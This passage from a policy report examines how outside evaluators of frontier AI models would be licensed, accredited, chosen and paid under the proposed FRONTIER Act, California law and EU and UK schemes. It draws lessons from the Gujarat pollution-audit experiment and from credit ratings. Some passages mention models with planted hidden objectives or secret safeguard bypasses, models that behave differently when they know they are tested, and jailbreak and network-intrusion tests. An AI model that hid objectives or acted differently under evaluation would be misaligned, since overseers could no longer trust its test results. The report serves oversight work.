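The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over losses caused by a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. This immunity is understandable when an IVO honestly misjudges a developer's safeguards, because a single claim could bankrupt it. But the wording might also cover accidents in the IVO's own tests. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could seriously harm more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so an IVO could be immune after a $2 billion accident but liable for a $2 million one. Congress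 could fix this by limiting the immunity to an IVO's judgements.

### Protecting good-faith testers

Many useful tests come from people who have no contract with the developer, such as academics who probe a public model. A developer might close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. Speakers at a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) called for a "safe harbor", a legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, said existing protections cover tests of software security but should explicitly extend to problems such as discrimination and harmful outputs. He also said examples of researchers who had held back from testing would strengthen the case for new laws.

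The FRONTIER Act's immunity covers only licensed IVOs. The Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, but Pellow could still sue someone for the testing that revealed a serious flaw in its filters.

A fair safe harbor would protect testers who use their own accounts, avoid other people's data, and give the developer a reasonable time to fix a dangerous flaw before they publish it. It should not excuse a tester whose model breaks into someone else's computer, because its owner never agreed to the test. Testers also need to know where to report flaws. Nicholas Carlini, a Google DeepMind researcher, pointed out at the workshop that a flaw in one model may affect every company that builds products on it. A registry office could receive these reports and pass them to the developer and to the businesses that rely on the model.

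## Who would accredit the evaluators?

If the law makes developers hire outside evaluators, some will look for one that is unlikely to find problems. Accreditation is meant to prevent this, but it only works if the authority that grants it also withdraws it from evaluators that stop being competent or independent. Governments could arrange accreditation in several ways, or do the testing themselves.

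| Arrangement | Example | Strongest case for it |
|---|---|---|
| A government agency licenses private verifiers, and only they may do the work | FRONTIER Act (proposed) | One authority can admit, supervise and remove verifiers, which can improve their methods without waiting for a new law |
| A national accreditation body assesses evaluators against international standards | EU notified bodies | Other industries have used the method for decades, and other countries may accept the result |
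| A state sets standards and keeps a list of evaluators that developers may use or ignore | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | It can start before experts agree on the best tests, and a mistake in the standards does less harm |
| The government does the testing | CAISI and the UK's AISI (both voluntary for developers) | The tester has no customers to please and can use classified information about weapons |

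### Licensing under the FRONTIER Act

Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, only a licensed IVO could judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. Compliance auditors would need "demonstrated competence" but not a licence, and the bill does not require any official to check their competence before an audit begins.

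An organisation that wanted a licence would first submit a plan describing the tests and measures it proposed to use, how it would recommend fixes and check that the developer had made them, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The plan would also list any subcontractors and the technical qualifications of the people doing the work.

To grant the licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to "ensure" an acceptable level of risk mitigation in the models it assessed. No plan could meet this standard if it were read literally, because an IVO can recommend a fix but only the developer can make it. Officials would probably ask instead whether the plan was likely to reveal serious weaknesses.

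A bigger problem is that an applicant could satisfy both requirements on paper by describing excellent methods, without ever having found a flaw in a model. The bill's list of required findings is open-ended, so the Under Secretary could add a practical test.

Requiring evaluators to be independent of the whole AI industry is stricter than requiring independence from a single client. METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The licensing rules would have to specify whether such help disqualifies an applicant.

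The rules would also provide for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, which would advise on, but not decide, whether to grant or revoke licences. This is useful because someone who can judge a hacking test may know little about biology. The bill does not mention licences limited to one kind of risk, but an IVO that was weak in biology could hire a specialist subcontractor. The subcontractor would have the same duties for its share of the work, and the IVO would remain responsible for the whole assessment.

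The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence after finding that:

- the IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate
- the IVO has departed from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work
- a material change has compromised its independence from the industry
- models it verified do not have, or did not have, acceptable levels of risk mitigation
- new technology has made its methods obsolete
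- it has failed to carry out its other duties under the Act

The rule on obsolete methods makes sense for a single outdated verifier, but it could affect many at once. If new models could recognise every behavioural test, all the IVOs that relied on such tests would be using obsolete methods, and the rule would require their licences to be revoked. The licensing provisions do not cover what a developer should do if its IVO loses its licence.

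### What would the revocation rule reward?

The rule about inadequate models has one exception. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure happened because the developer did not carry it out. The bill would protect IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophic risks, so losing the licence would be the main penalty for missing such a risk.

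This would give an IVO a good reason to look hard for problems. If it ignored a weakness to please one client, it could lose its business with all of them.

But the rule would also reward long reports. Suppose Pellow has grown large enough to need an IVO. One IVO reports the four weaknesses it considers serious, while another lists 140 and recommends a fix for each. A year later, Pellow's model fails because of a fault that only the second IVO had listed. Only that IVO could use the exception, although its report would have been much less useful to an official deciding what Pellow should fix first.

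The bill would also discourage IVOs from approving a developer's fixes. Pellow would have 14 days to describe its response to a report, and the IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response was adequate. An IVO that called it adequate would weaken its defence if the model later failed, so a cautious one would often withhold approval. It might also refuse clients with unfamiliar or very powerful models, which most need examination. IVOs would also have a reason to be lenient, because they would want to keep paying clients, but there is no reason to expect these pressures to cancel out.

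The rule is especially hard on an IVO that admits a mistake. Suppose an IVO reports in March that Pellow's safeguards are adequate, then discovers in August that it overlooked the model's ability to break into networks. The IVO must report this within seven days, and Pellow fixes the problem immediately. But the safeguards were inadequate from March to August, and the exception doesn't apply because Pellow had not ignored any advice. On a literal reading, the Under Secretary must therefore revoke the IVO's licence. An IVO that hid the mistake would be breaking the law, but officials might never find out.

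Officials could avoid this outcome by declining to make the finding that forces them to revoke a licence, especially if there were few other IVOs. The threat of revocation would then lose much of its effect. A better rule would depend on whether a competent verifier using the approved methods should have found the weakness. It would also let the Under Secretary suspend or restrict a licence, and treat a prompt admission as a reason for leniency.

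### The case for a market in verification

The bill resembles a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, who also worked on the 2023 and 2024 registry proposals, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) suggests that governments should set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators lack the knowledge to write good technical rules, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. Private regulators competing for business would have a reason to develop better methods, and the government would supervise them.

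Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification and takes no corporate donations, made a similar case when it welcomed the FRONTIER Act. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said AI moves too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers should be "accountable for real-world outcomes". Fathom also wants the government to have more ways to make developers fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

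This argument works best when officials can observe the outcomes. If private regulators supervised self-driving cars, officials could compare crash rates and drop the worst regulator within a few years. Catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons. Suppose the clients of a careful verifier together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a careless one have a 2% chance. After five years, the careful verifier would have a 95% chance of a clean record (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95) and the careless one a 90% chance (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90), so officials would probably see two clean records.

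Developers would soon learn which independent verification organisation (IVO) was cheaper and less demanding. Unless officials had another way to measure quality, competition would favour the worse one. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can take on, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are. Congress could usefully add a measure of how often IVOs find the flaws that exist.

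### California's standards and list

California began with a much lighter arrangement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether an IVO can assess a model's risks and identify suitable methods, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from its client's control.

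The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, failures to follow standards, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. Unlike the federal bill, the law does not list the later failure of a model as a separate ground, so an IVO that did careful work but missed a flaw could probably keep its designation. This avoids most of the bad incentives in the federal rule, but it could also let an IVO keep its designation by carefully following a poor method.

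A designation has little legal force. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and the agency must state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit that followed the agency's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

Earlier versions of the bill, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows, would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify models. Courts would then have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing proved otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the most lenient certifier. A later version would have had a commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly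 analysis. The enacted law includes none of these provisions.

California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, the people or organisations that check whether an AI system complies with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as chapter 178 of that year's statutes. A register like this helps developers find auditors and helps the state keep track of them. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency estimated a cost of $5 million to $10 million a year for a July 2025 version, which would also have let the public report misconduct by auditors.

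OpenAI and Anthropic supported both bills, as MLex (2026) reports. Their support committed them to little, since the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the framework as voluntary. BSA, a software industry group, objected that the state might favour particular methods before they had matured, and that people might come to expect a state-designated IVO even where other checks would work better. The first objection is reasonable, although the law requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. The second is less persuasive while hiring an IVO remains optional.

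### California's proposed licence

The state may soon replace the voluntary scheme. Newsom asked four experts to recommend stronger AI safety laws. They were Hadfield, the technology policy scholars Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, and Jason Goldman, a former White House official. His office released their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November 2026. The report recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

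California would license IVOs and could revoke the licences of those that were not independent or expert enough, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluators to developers. That would depart sharply from the market Hadfield and Clark proposed, in which developers choose their own evaluators.

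None of this is binding. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing frontier AI, wants Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using powers he already has. If legislators create a licence, they can reuse most of the criteria SB 813 requires. They would still have to decide what happens to an IVO that approves a model later found to be dangerous, and SB 813's focus on the quality of the work is a better starting point than the federal rule.

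### Accreditation against international standards

Many countries already have a national body that checks the organisations that check products. In Britain this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which assesses laboratories that test medical samples or building materials but does no such testing itself. International standards set separate requirements for accreditation bodies and for the laboratories they assess.

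| Standard | Who must meet it | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | The authority that decides which evaluators are competent |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | An evaluator measuring whether a model can carry out a cyberattack |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies, which often rely on professional judgement | An evaluator judging whether a developer's safeguards are good enough |
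| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes or services | An organisation certifying that a model meets a published standard |

A laboratory that wants accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 must show that its methods work and estimate the uncertainty in its results. These requirements would suit capability tests fairly well but would be harder to meet for alignment tests, since AISI and OpenAI reported very different rates for supply-chain attacks by the same model. Certification under ISO/IEC 17065 needs a standard that a product can meet, and no alignment test yet justifies a pass mark. An accreditation system for AI should therefore begin with testing and inspection, and leave model certification until later.

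The EU combines accreditation with a decision by a public authority. A notified body is an organisation that an EU country has approved to assess certain products, such as medical devices, before companies can sell them. Under the AI Act, an organisation that wants to become a notified body tells a national authority what kinds of assessment it wants to do, and includes an accreditation certificate if it has one. The authority checks the application and notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant has a certificate, and two months if it doesn't. The authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval.

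This arrangement has the advantage that technical specialists judge competence while an accountable public body keeps the legal power. But notified bodies assess only certain high-risk systems, such as some biometric systems and AI built into products that already need outside assessment. They have no role in approving general-purpose models, and the EU's code of practice lets developers use unaccredited evaluators.

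The UK government has decided to wait before accrediting AI evaluators. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three options: certifying individual evaluators, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. The government prefers to start with individuals. A group of professional and standards bodies would first write a voluntary code of ethics and list the skills evaluators need, and a certificate or professional register would follow.

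The roadmap judges the market too immature for accreditation because there are few standards to assess firms against and the firms offer very different services. It also warns that certifying a method could suggest a consensus that doesn't exist and make the method harder to update. In one scheme for cybersecurity products, certification took an average of six months to a year, while the FRONTIER Act sets a maximum gap of about six months between assessment reports.

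At the time, UKAS was piloting accreditation for organisations that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS checks the certifier, and the certifier checks how a company manages AI. A company could get certified even if nobody had tested whether its model could break into a network.

The UK's caution is reasonable for its whole AI assurance market, which ranges from bias audits to governance advice. Frontier safety testing is much narrower, and an accreditor could start with one well-understood task, such as checking that a new model blocks a private set of known jailbreaks. Certifying individuals first would also miss problems with their employers, because a skilled evaluator can work for a firm that depends on one client or stores model weights carelessly.

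### Could the government test everything itself?

If CAISI, AISI or the new centre at Binghamton tested every registered model, nobody would need to license private verifiers. Officials would learn directly how models fail, and no tester would lose business by reporting bad news. But the government would be judging its own competence. It could reduce this problem by having an outside accreditor assess its laboratories, as many public forensic laboratories already do.

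A government laboratory could also improve any of the other arrangements by preparing the tests that private evaluators must pass and repeating a sample of their work. This would need far fewer staff than testing every model.

### What would prove that an evaluator is competent?

An accreditation should state which work it covers. An evaluator that is good at finding jailbreaks may be unable to judge a biology test, and neither skill shows that it can find a hidden objective. Few organisations could be competent in every field that evaluation can involve. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues warn in guidelines for policymakers that it can call for experts in fields from cybersecurity to mental health, Jefferson Public Radio reports.

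Evaluations with narrow scopes can miss dangers outside them. Pellow had promised only biology tests, but the danger turned out to be in cyberattacks. Three specialists who each examined one listed risk could all do good work and still miss something that was not on the list. One lead evaluator should therefore be responsible for looking for unexpected dangers and calling in the right specialist.

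The best evidence of an evaluator's competence would be a proficiency test, in which the accreditor supplies a sample whose contents it already knows. Laboratories in other fields routinely take such tests. For AI, the sample would be a model with a planted flaw. Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment shows how such a test could work.

Suppose an accreditor prepares ten models and plants flaws, such as a hidden objective or a safeguard with a secret bypass, in five of them. The evaluators don't know how many models have flaws. An evaluator that tossed a coin for each model would classify at least nine correctly only about 1% of the time (11/1,024). Including models without planted flaws prevents an evaluator from getting full marks by reporting a flaw in every model. The accreditor would still need to investigate any flaws reported in these models, since the evaluator might have found a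 real one that nobody planted.

A small test can rule out incompetence but cannot prove great skill. If an evaluator found ten planted flaws out of ten, the accreditor could be 95% confident only that the evaluator finds more than about 74% of such flaws (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The evaluator would have to find 29 out of 29 to support a rate above 90% with the same confidence. The accreditor could save money by running many of the tests on small models, but success on those might not carry over to frontier models.

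Planted flaws may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Evaluators may work harder when they know they are being tested, just as AI models may behave differently when they know it. A regulator could avoid this by asking a developer to secretly give its evaluator an altered model during an ordinary assessment. The accreditor should also prepare new flaws for each round, because evaluators may tell one another about the old ones.

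Accreditors must also recheck evaluators. ISO/IEC 17011 allows up to five years between full reassessments, with smaller checks in between. An evaluator accredited in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, could therefore go without a full reassessment until December 2026. A yearly proficiency test would suit frontier AI better, with an extra test when models gain an ability that existing methods evaluate poorly.

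The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order another assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. Officials should use this power on a random sample of reports as well as suspicious ones, so that IVOs can't predict which ones officials will choose. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. Accredited competitors could judge even work whose findings are too dangerous to publish.

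### Would other countries accept the accreditation?

An evaluator approved in Britain will want to work for developers in the United States without repeating the whole approval process. In other fields, accreditation bodies make this easier by assessing one another against ISO/IEC 17011. Those that pass can sign international agreements to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent.

An agreement that recognises evaluators' technical competence does not oblige a government to accept them for legal purposes. British notified bodies lost their EU status when the Brexit transition period ended in 2020, even though their laboratories and staff had not changed. Legal recognition across borders requires an agreement between governments, and the AI Act allows bodies from countries that have one with the EU to act as notified bodies.

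American law has little on this so far. Under SB 813, California's agency must align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and accept audits done under similar requirements if they also meet its own. The FRONTIER Act's licensing provisions do not mention foreign accreditation. Jefferson Public Radio reports that nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. But O'Shaughnessy expects an international framework to be very hard to create before the United States has a domestic one.

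Mutual recognition could also let evaluators choose the easiest accreditor. If one country accredited evaluators on paperwork alone and every other country had to accept its decision, the strictest accreditors would soon have few applicants. Countries could prevent this by recognising only evaluators that had passed a common proficiency test. Their government laboratories could take turns preparing the flawed models for the test, so that no country's evaluators would know in advance what to look for.

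## Who would choose and pay the evaluators?

In most of the laws and bills that require outside evaluation, the developer chooses the evaluator and pays its fee. This gives the evaluator a reason to soften its findings, because a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. The evaluator can do this without lying, by leaving an awkward test out of its plan or describing a serious failure as rare.

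Evaluators would still face pressure if developers stopped paying them, because developers also decide who sees their unreleased models. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her they must be careful so that companies let them back in. She asks what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts.

METR and Redwood Research, the non-profits that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, have described a similar pressure on themselves. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced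 how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This suggests that even careful evaluators consider future invitations when they write their reports.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls evaluators under contract to a developer "second-party" and uses "third-party" only for outside researchers. By that definition, the audits that Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act call "third-party" are second-party audits.

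### What evaluators have asked for

Evaluators set out their own terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It concerns evaluators who work inside AI companies, and its main demands would suit any outside evaluation:

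- Companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
- Each company should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them explain where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to limited and temporary redactions, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
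- Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

The letter describes the kind of evaluators companies should rely on but leaves the choice to the companies. Several signatories lead organisations that could be hired as evaluators.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) doubts that the Forum's twelve member organisations are independent. He traces their money to charities whose donors also invest in AI companies, and finds that staff move freely between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. These ties are a fair reason for public distrust, but they don't show that any evaluator softened a finding.

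Bak-Coleman's more practical criticism, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), concerns AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Its checklist includes a question about whether an evaluator's staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. He points out that this misses people who have just left the company or hope to join it. He cites METR's disclosures about an assessment of Anthropic, where the answer to the employment question was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

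Most experts in frontier safety work for the companies that build the models, according to an article in Fortune (2026), so banning everyone with a recent tie would exclude much of the available expertise. A better rule would require evaluators to disclose ties from the past four years and bar people from assessing a company they recently left or are negotiating with.

### The Gujarat experiment

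The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and the plants in the study hired and paid private firms to do it. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000.

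The researchers took 473 plants and, for a randomly chosen half, changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

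Near the end, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system. They found about 56% of readings within the legal limits, while auditors had reported about 85%. For one air pollutant, the engineers found 59% of plants over the limit, while auditors had reported 7%. Auditors had mostly reported figures just below the limit, which were unlikely to attract attention.

Under the new system, the gap between the compliance rates reported by auditors and by engineers shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations under the new one, which is strong evidence that the incentives changed the reports.

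The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary), mainly because their waste water became cleaner. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because honest reports put only the worst polluters at much risk of severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities more than 70% of the time, compared with under 10% when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the average fall is less certain, because it partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group.

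Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that those payments mattered. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could still bribe its auditor if there were no repeat checks. Auditors known for leniency would still win more business if plants chose their own auditors, and auditors who were paid too little would still skip measurements.

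### Credit ratings and the Boeing 737 MAX

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could shop around for the credit rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating this mistake.

Two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues support that account. The first found that one rating agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt more accurately than the team that dealt with business, and that the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. The second compared an agency paid by bond issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Both studies suggest that competition for clients distorted the ratings, though neither was an experiment. Greater expertise would not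 have fixed this, because the agency in the first study already had people who judged the risk better.

In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to require payment upfront. A bond seller could no longer withhold the fee after a bad rating, but it could still take its next bond to another agency.

The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates a different failure. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software pushed their noses down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf but depended on Boeing for their salaries and careers. A congressional investigation in 2020 found that some of them had failed to pass important information to the FAA.

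The FAA relied on people inside the company to tell it what was wrong, and that information did not always reach the agency. Competition for clients did not cause this problem. An AI law could guard against it by having evaluators report directly to the regulator, as the FRONTIER Act would require of IVOs.

### How much of this applies to AI?

The incentive to please a client is probably stronger in AI. An audit team in Gujarat could take on 15 plants a year, so losing one reduced its work by at most about 7% of a full workload. An evaluator of frontier models may have only four or five possible clients. Duflo and colleagues note that a small market can also reward a reputation for honesty but, judging by recent American history, this is probably not enough without supervision.

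Repeat checks are harder to apply to AI models. Two engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar readings, but AISI and OpenAI reported very different rates of supply-chain attacks by the same model. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that broader tests, such as testing several AI agents working together, introduce more sources of variation.

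If a law paid AI evaluators according to how well they agreed with a second evaluator, they would learn to run the most conventional tests, because an unusual test that exposed a new danger could cost them money. The second evaluator should therefore begin by repeating the first one's tests on the same version of the model with the same settings. Suppose the first evaluator reports that Pellow's model failed to break into a network in 20 out of 20 runs, but the model succeeds in 7 of 20 when the second evaluator repeats the test. If the true success rate is about 35%, the chance of 20 straight failures is less than 1 in 5,000 (0.65²⁰ ≈ 0.0002), and officials would have good reason to investigate.

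Such a check can catch invented or omitted results, but not a badly chosen set of tests. Another expert has to judge that choice, and an honest disagreement between experts should not reduce anyone's pay.

Random assignment also works best when many firms can do the job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more volunteered than the experiment could use. Only a few organisations can test whether a frontier model has hidden objectives or could help someone make biological weapons, so a random draw might involve two or three candidates. AI evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems, while a Gujarat auditor spent about three days a year at each plant. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need this kind of preparation.

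### The developers' case for choosing

Developers want to choose evaluators partly because they know what expertise is needed to test a new model. OpenAI argues that sustained relationships based on trusted access and shared knowledge help everyone keep up with new risks. The Frontier Model Forum says its members aim for assessments that are rigorous, secure and suited to their purpose. Choosing can also save time, because a developer can call back a team that already knows its systems, while an agency might take weeks to find evaluators.

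Security is the more serious concern. Reuters reports that AI companies have discussed ways to prevent leaks to rivals, including having employees watch embedded evaluators work and barring those evaluators from working at two companies at once. Such a ban would make secrets safer, but it might force an organisation with only a few specialists to depend on one client.

Developers who choose their own evaluators also have some power over what those evaluators publish. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. A company with such a policy could regain approval rights by switching to a new evaluator. OpenAI said it does not seek approval rights over the full text of reports, though it redacts confidential information.

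These are good reasons for vetting evaluators and consulting developers, but not for letting developers make the final choice. A regulator could draw up a list of people cleared to handle secrets before any model was ready, and appoint evaluators for two or three years at a time. The developer could object to an appointment for a stated reason, such as an evaluator's plan to join a competitor, and the regulator would decide whether the objection was fair.

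### Comparing the remedies

Having the regulator assign evaluators is the most effective way to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. But officials could then assign a hostile evaluator to a company they disliked or a lenient one to a company they favoured. Choosing at random among qualified candidates would prevent much of this. No American jurisdiction has yet committed to assignment for frontier AI, and California's expert report recommended only that the state consider it.

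Under a pooled levy, all developers would pay into one fund, which would pay the evaluators. An article on Tech Policy Press proposes a similar "AI Assessment Fund" because philanthropic money is unpredictable and too scarce to support the field. Siegel-Singh wants governments to contribute as well, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment. A fund would also meet the evaluators' demand for income that continues after an unflattering report, provided the companies did not control its board.

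But a fund is a weak remedy if developers still choose their evaluators. If the fund pays but Pellow can pick any evaluator, evaluators will still compete for Pellow's favor. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about plants and their auditors.

Rotation limits how close an evaluator and a client can become. Gujarat had a three-year limit before the experiment, but auditors still filed false reports. When the client picks the replacement, rotation gives it another chance to shop for a lenient one. Rotation also discards what the old evaluator has learned. It makes more sense at the end of an assigned term, when the next evaluator can look for anything the last one missed.

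Bans on financial interests prevent evaluators from owning shares in the developer they assess. They should also cover competitors, since an evaluator partly owned by a rival might gain from a harsh report. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025 and that Goodfire now assesses OpenAI's training. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require disclosure of any stake Anthropic still held. But even an evaluator with no shareholdings may hope for another contract from the developer.

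Using several evaluators for each model helps most when they work differently. If two evaluators each have a 60% chance of finding a flaw and their chances are independent, at least one will find it 84% of the time (1 − 0.4² = 0.84). The benefit shrinks if both run similar tests or want the same client's approval. For the largest developers, a good arrangement would be for the company to choose one evaluator and the regulator to assign another at random. The developer would get a specialist it trusts, and that specialist would know that an evaluator the developer didn't choose was examining the same model.

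### The FRONTIER Act's payment rules

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives leaves the choice with the developer for both compliance audits and IVO assessments.

| What changed in Gujarat | Compliance audit under the bill | IVO assessment under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | The developer chooses | The developer chooses among licensed IVOs |
| A central fund paid a flat fee | The developer may pay, but the fee can't depend on the results | The IVO section has no payment rule; later regulations must cover conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding |
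| Engineers repeated a random 20% of readings | No repeat checks | The Under Secretary may order a repeat but doesn't have to |
| Accurate auditors earned more | No reward for accuracy | No reward, but an IVO can lose its licence over a model with inadequate safeguards |

The bill looks more like Gujarat's old system than the reformed one tested in the experiment. The old system also relied on qualified auditors and the threat of removal for bad work, and it had a rotation rule that the bill lacks.

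The ban on fees that depend on results is worth having, but it works much like the upfront payments in credit rating. Pellow could pay its auditor in full for a critical report and then never hire it again. The audit clause also does not stop Pellow from dismissing an auditor before the report is finished if the auditor seems likely to criticise it.

For compliance audits, the bill also bars either side from having "a financial interest in the other". It does not define that phrase, so an auditor that earned far more from advising Pellow than from auditing it could argue that this was allowed. US law already restricts the other services that financial auditors may sell to companies they audit. Congress could copy that restriction for compliance auditors and extend both it and the ban on result-based fees to IVOs.

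The bill's closest equivalent to Gujarat's unannounced checks is the Under Secretary's power to order a developer to "obtain" a repeat assessment. But the clause does not prevent the developer from choosing the second assessor too, and the regulator should choose instead.

The bill already requires large developers to pay fees to cover the cost of registration. Congress could expand those fees to fund assigned evaluators and repeat checks. It could start with the compliance audits, because a developer's written promises are the closest equivalent to the fixed limits that Gujarat's auditors had to check.

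## What would the registry record, and who could read it?

A model's entry needs enough detail for someone who wasn't involved in the evaluation to understand what the evaluator found and judge how far to trust it. An official who reads the entry two years later may have nobody to ask, because the evaluator may have moved on to other work and the developer may have replaced the model several times.

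McKernon and colleagues list seven things a registry could request about a developer's own tests:

- the types of evaluation
- the methods
- the main scores
- the results for individual questions
- the outcome of attempts to defeat the safeguards
- the risks found and proposed remedies
- any ways the model's behaviour departed from its intended goals

This list is meant for developers reporting on themselves, so it doesn't cover who did the testing, what access the testers had or how hard they tried. An entry based on an outside evaluation needs all three, and an expiry date.

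The table shows what a full entry for Pellow's model might look like. **Every detail is invented, including the evaluator.**

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
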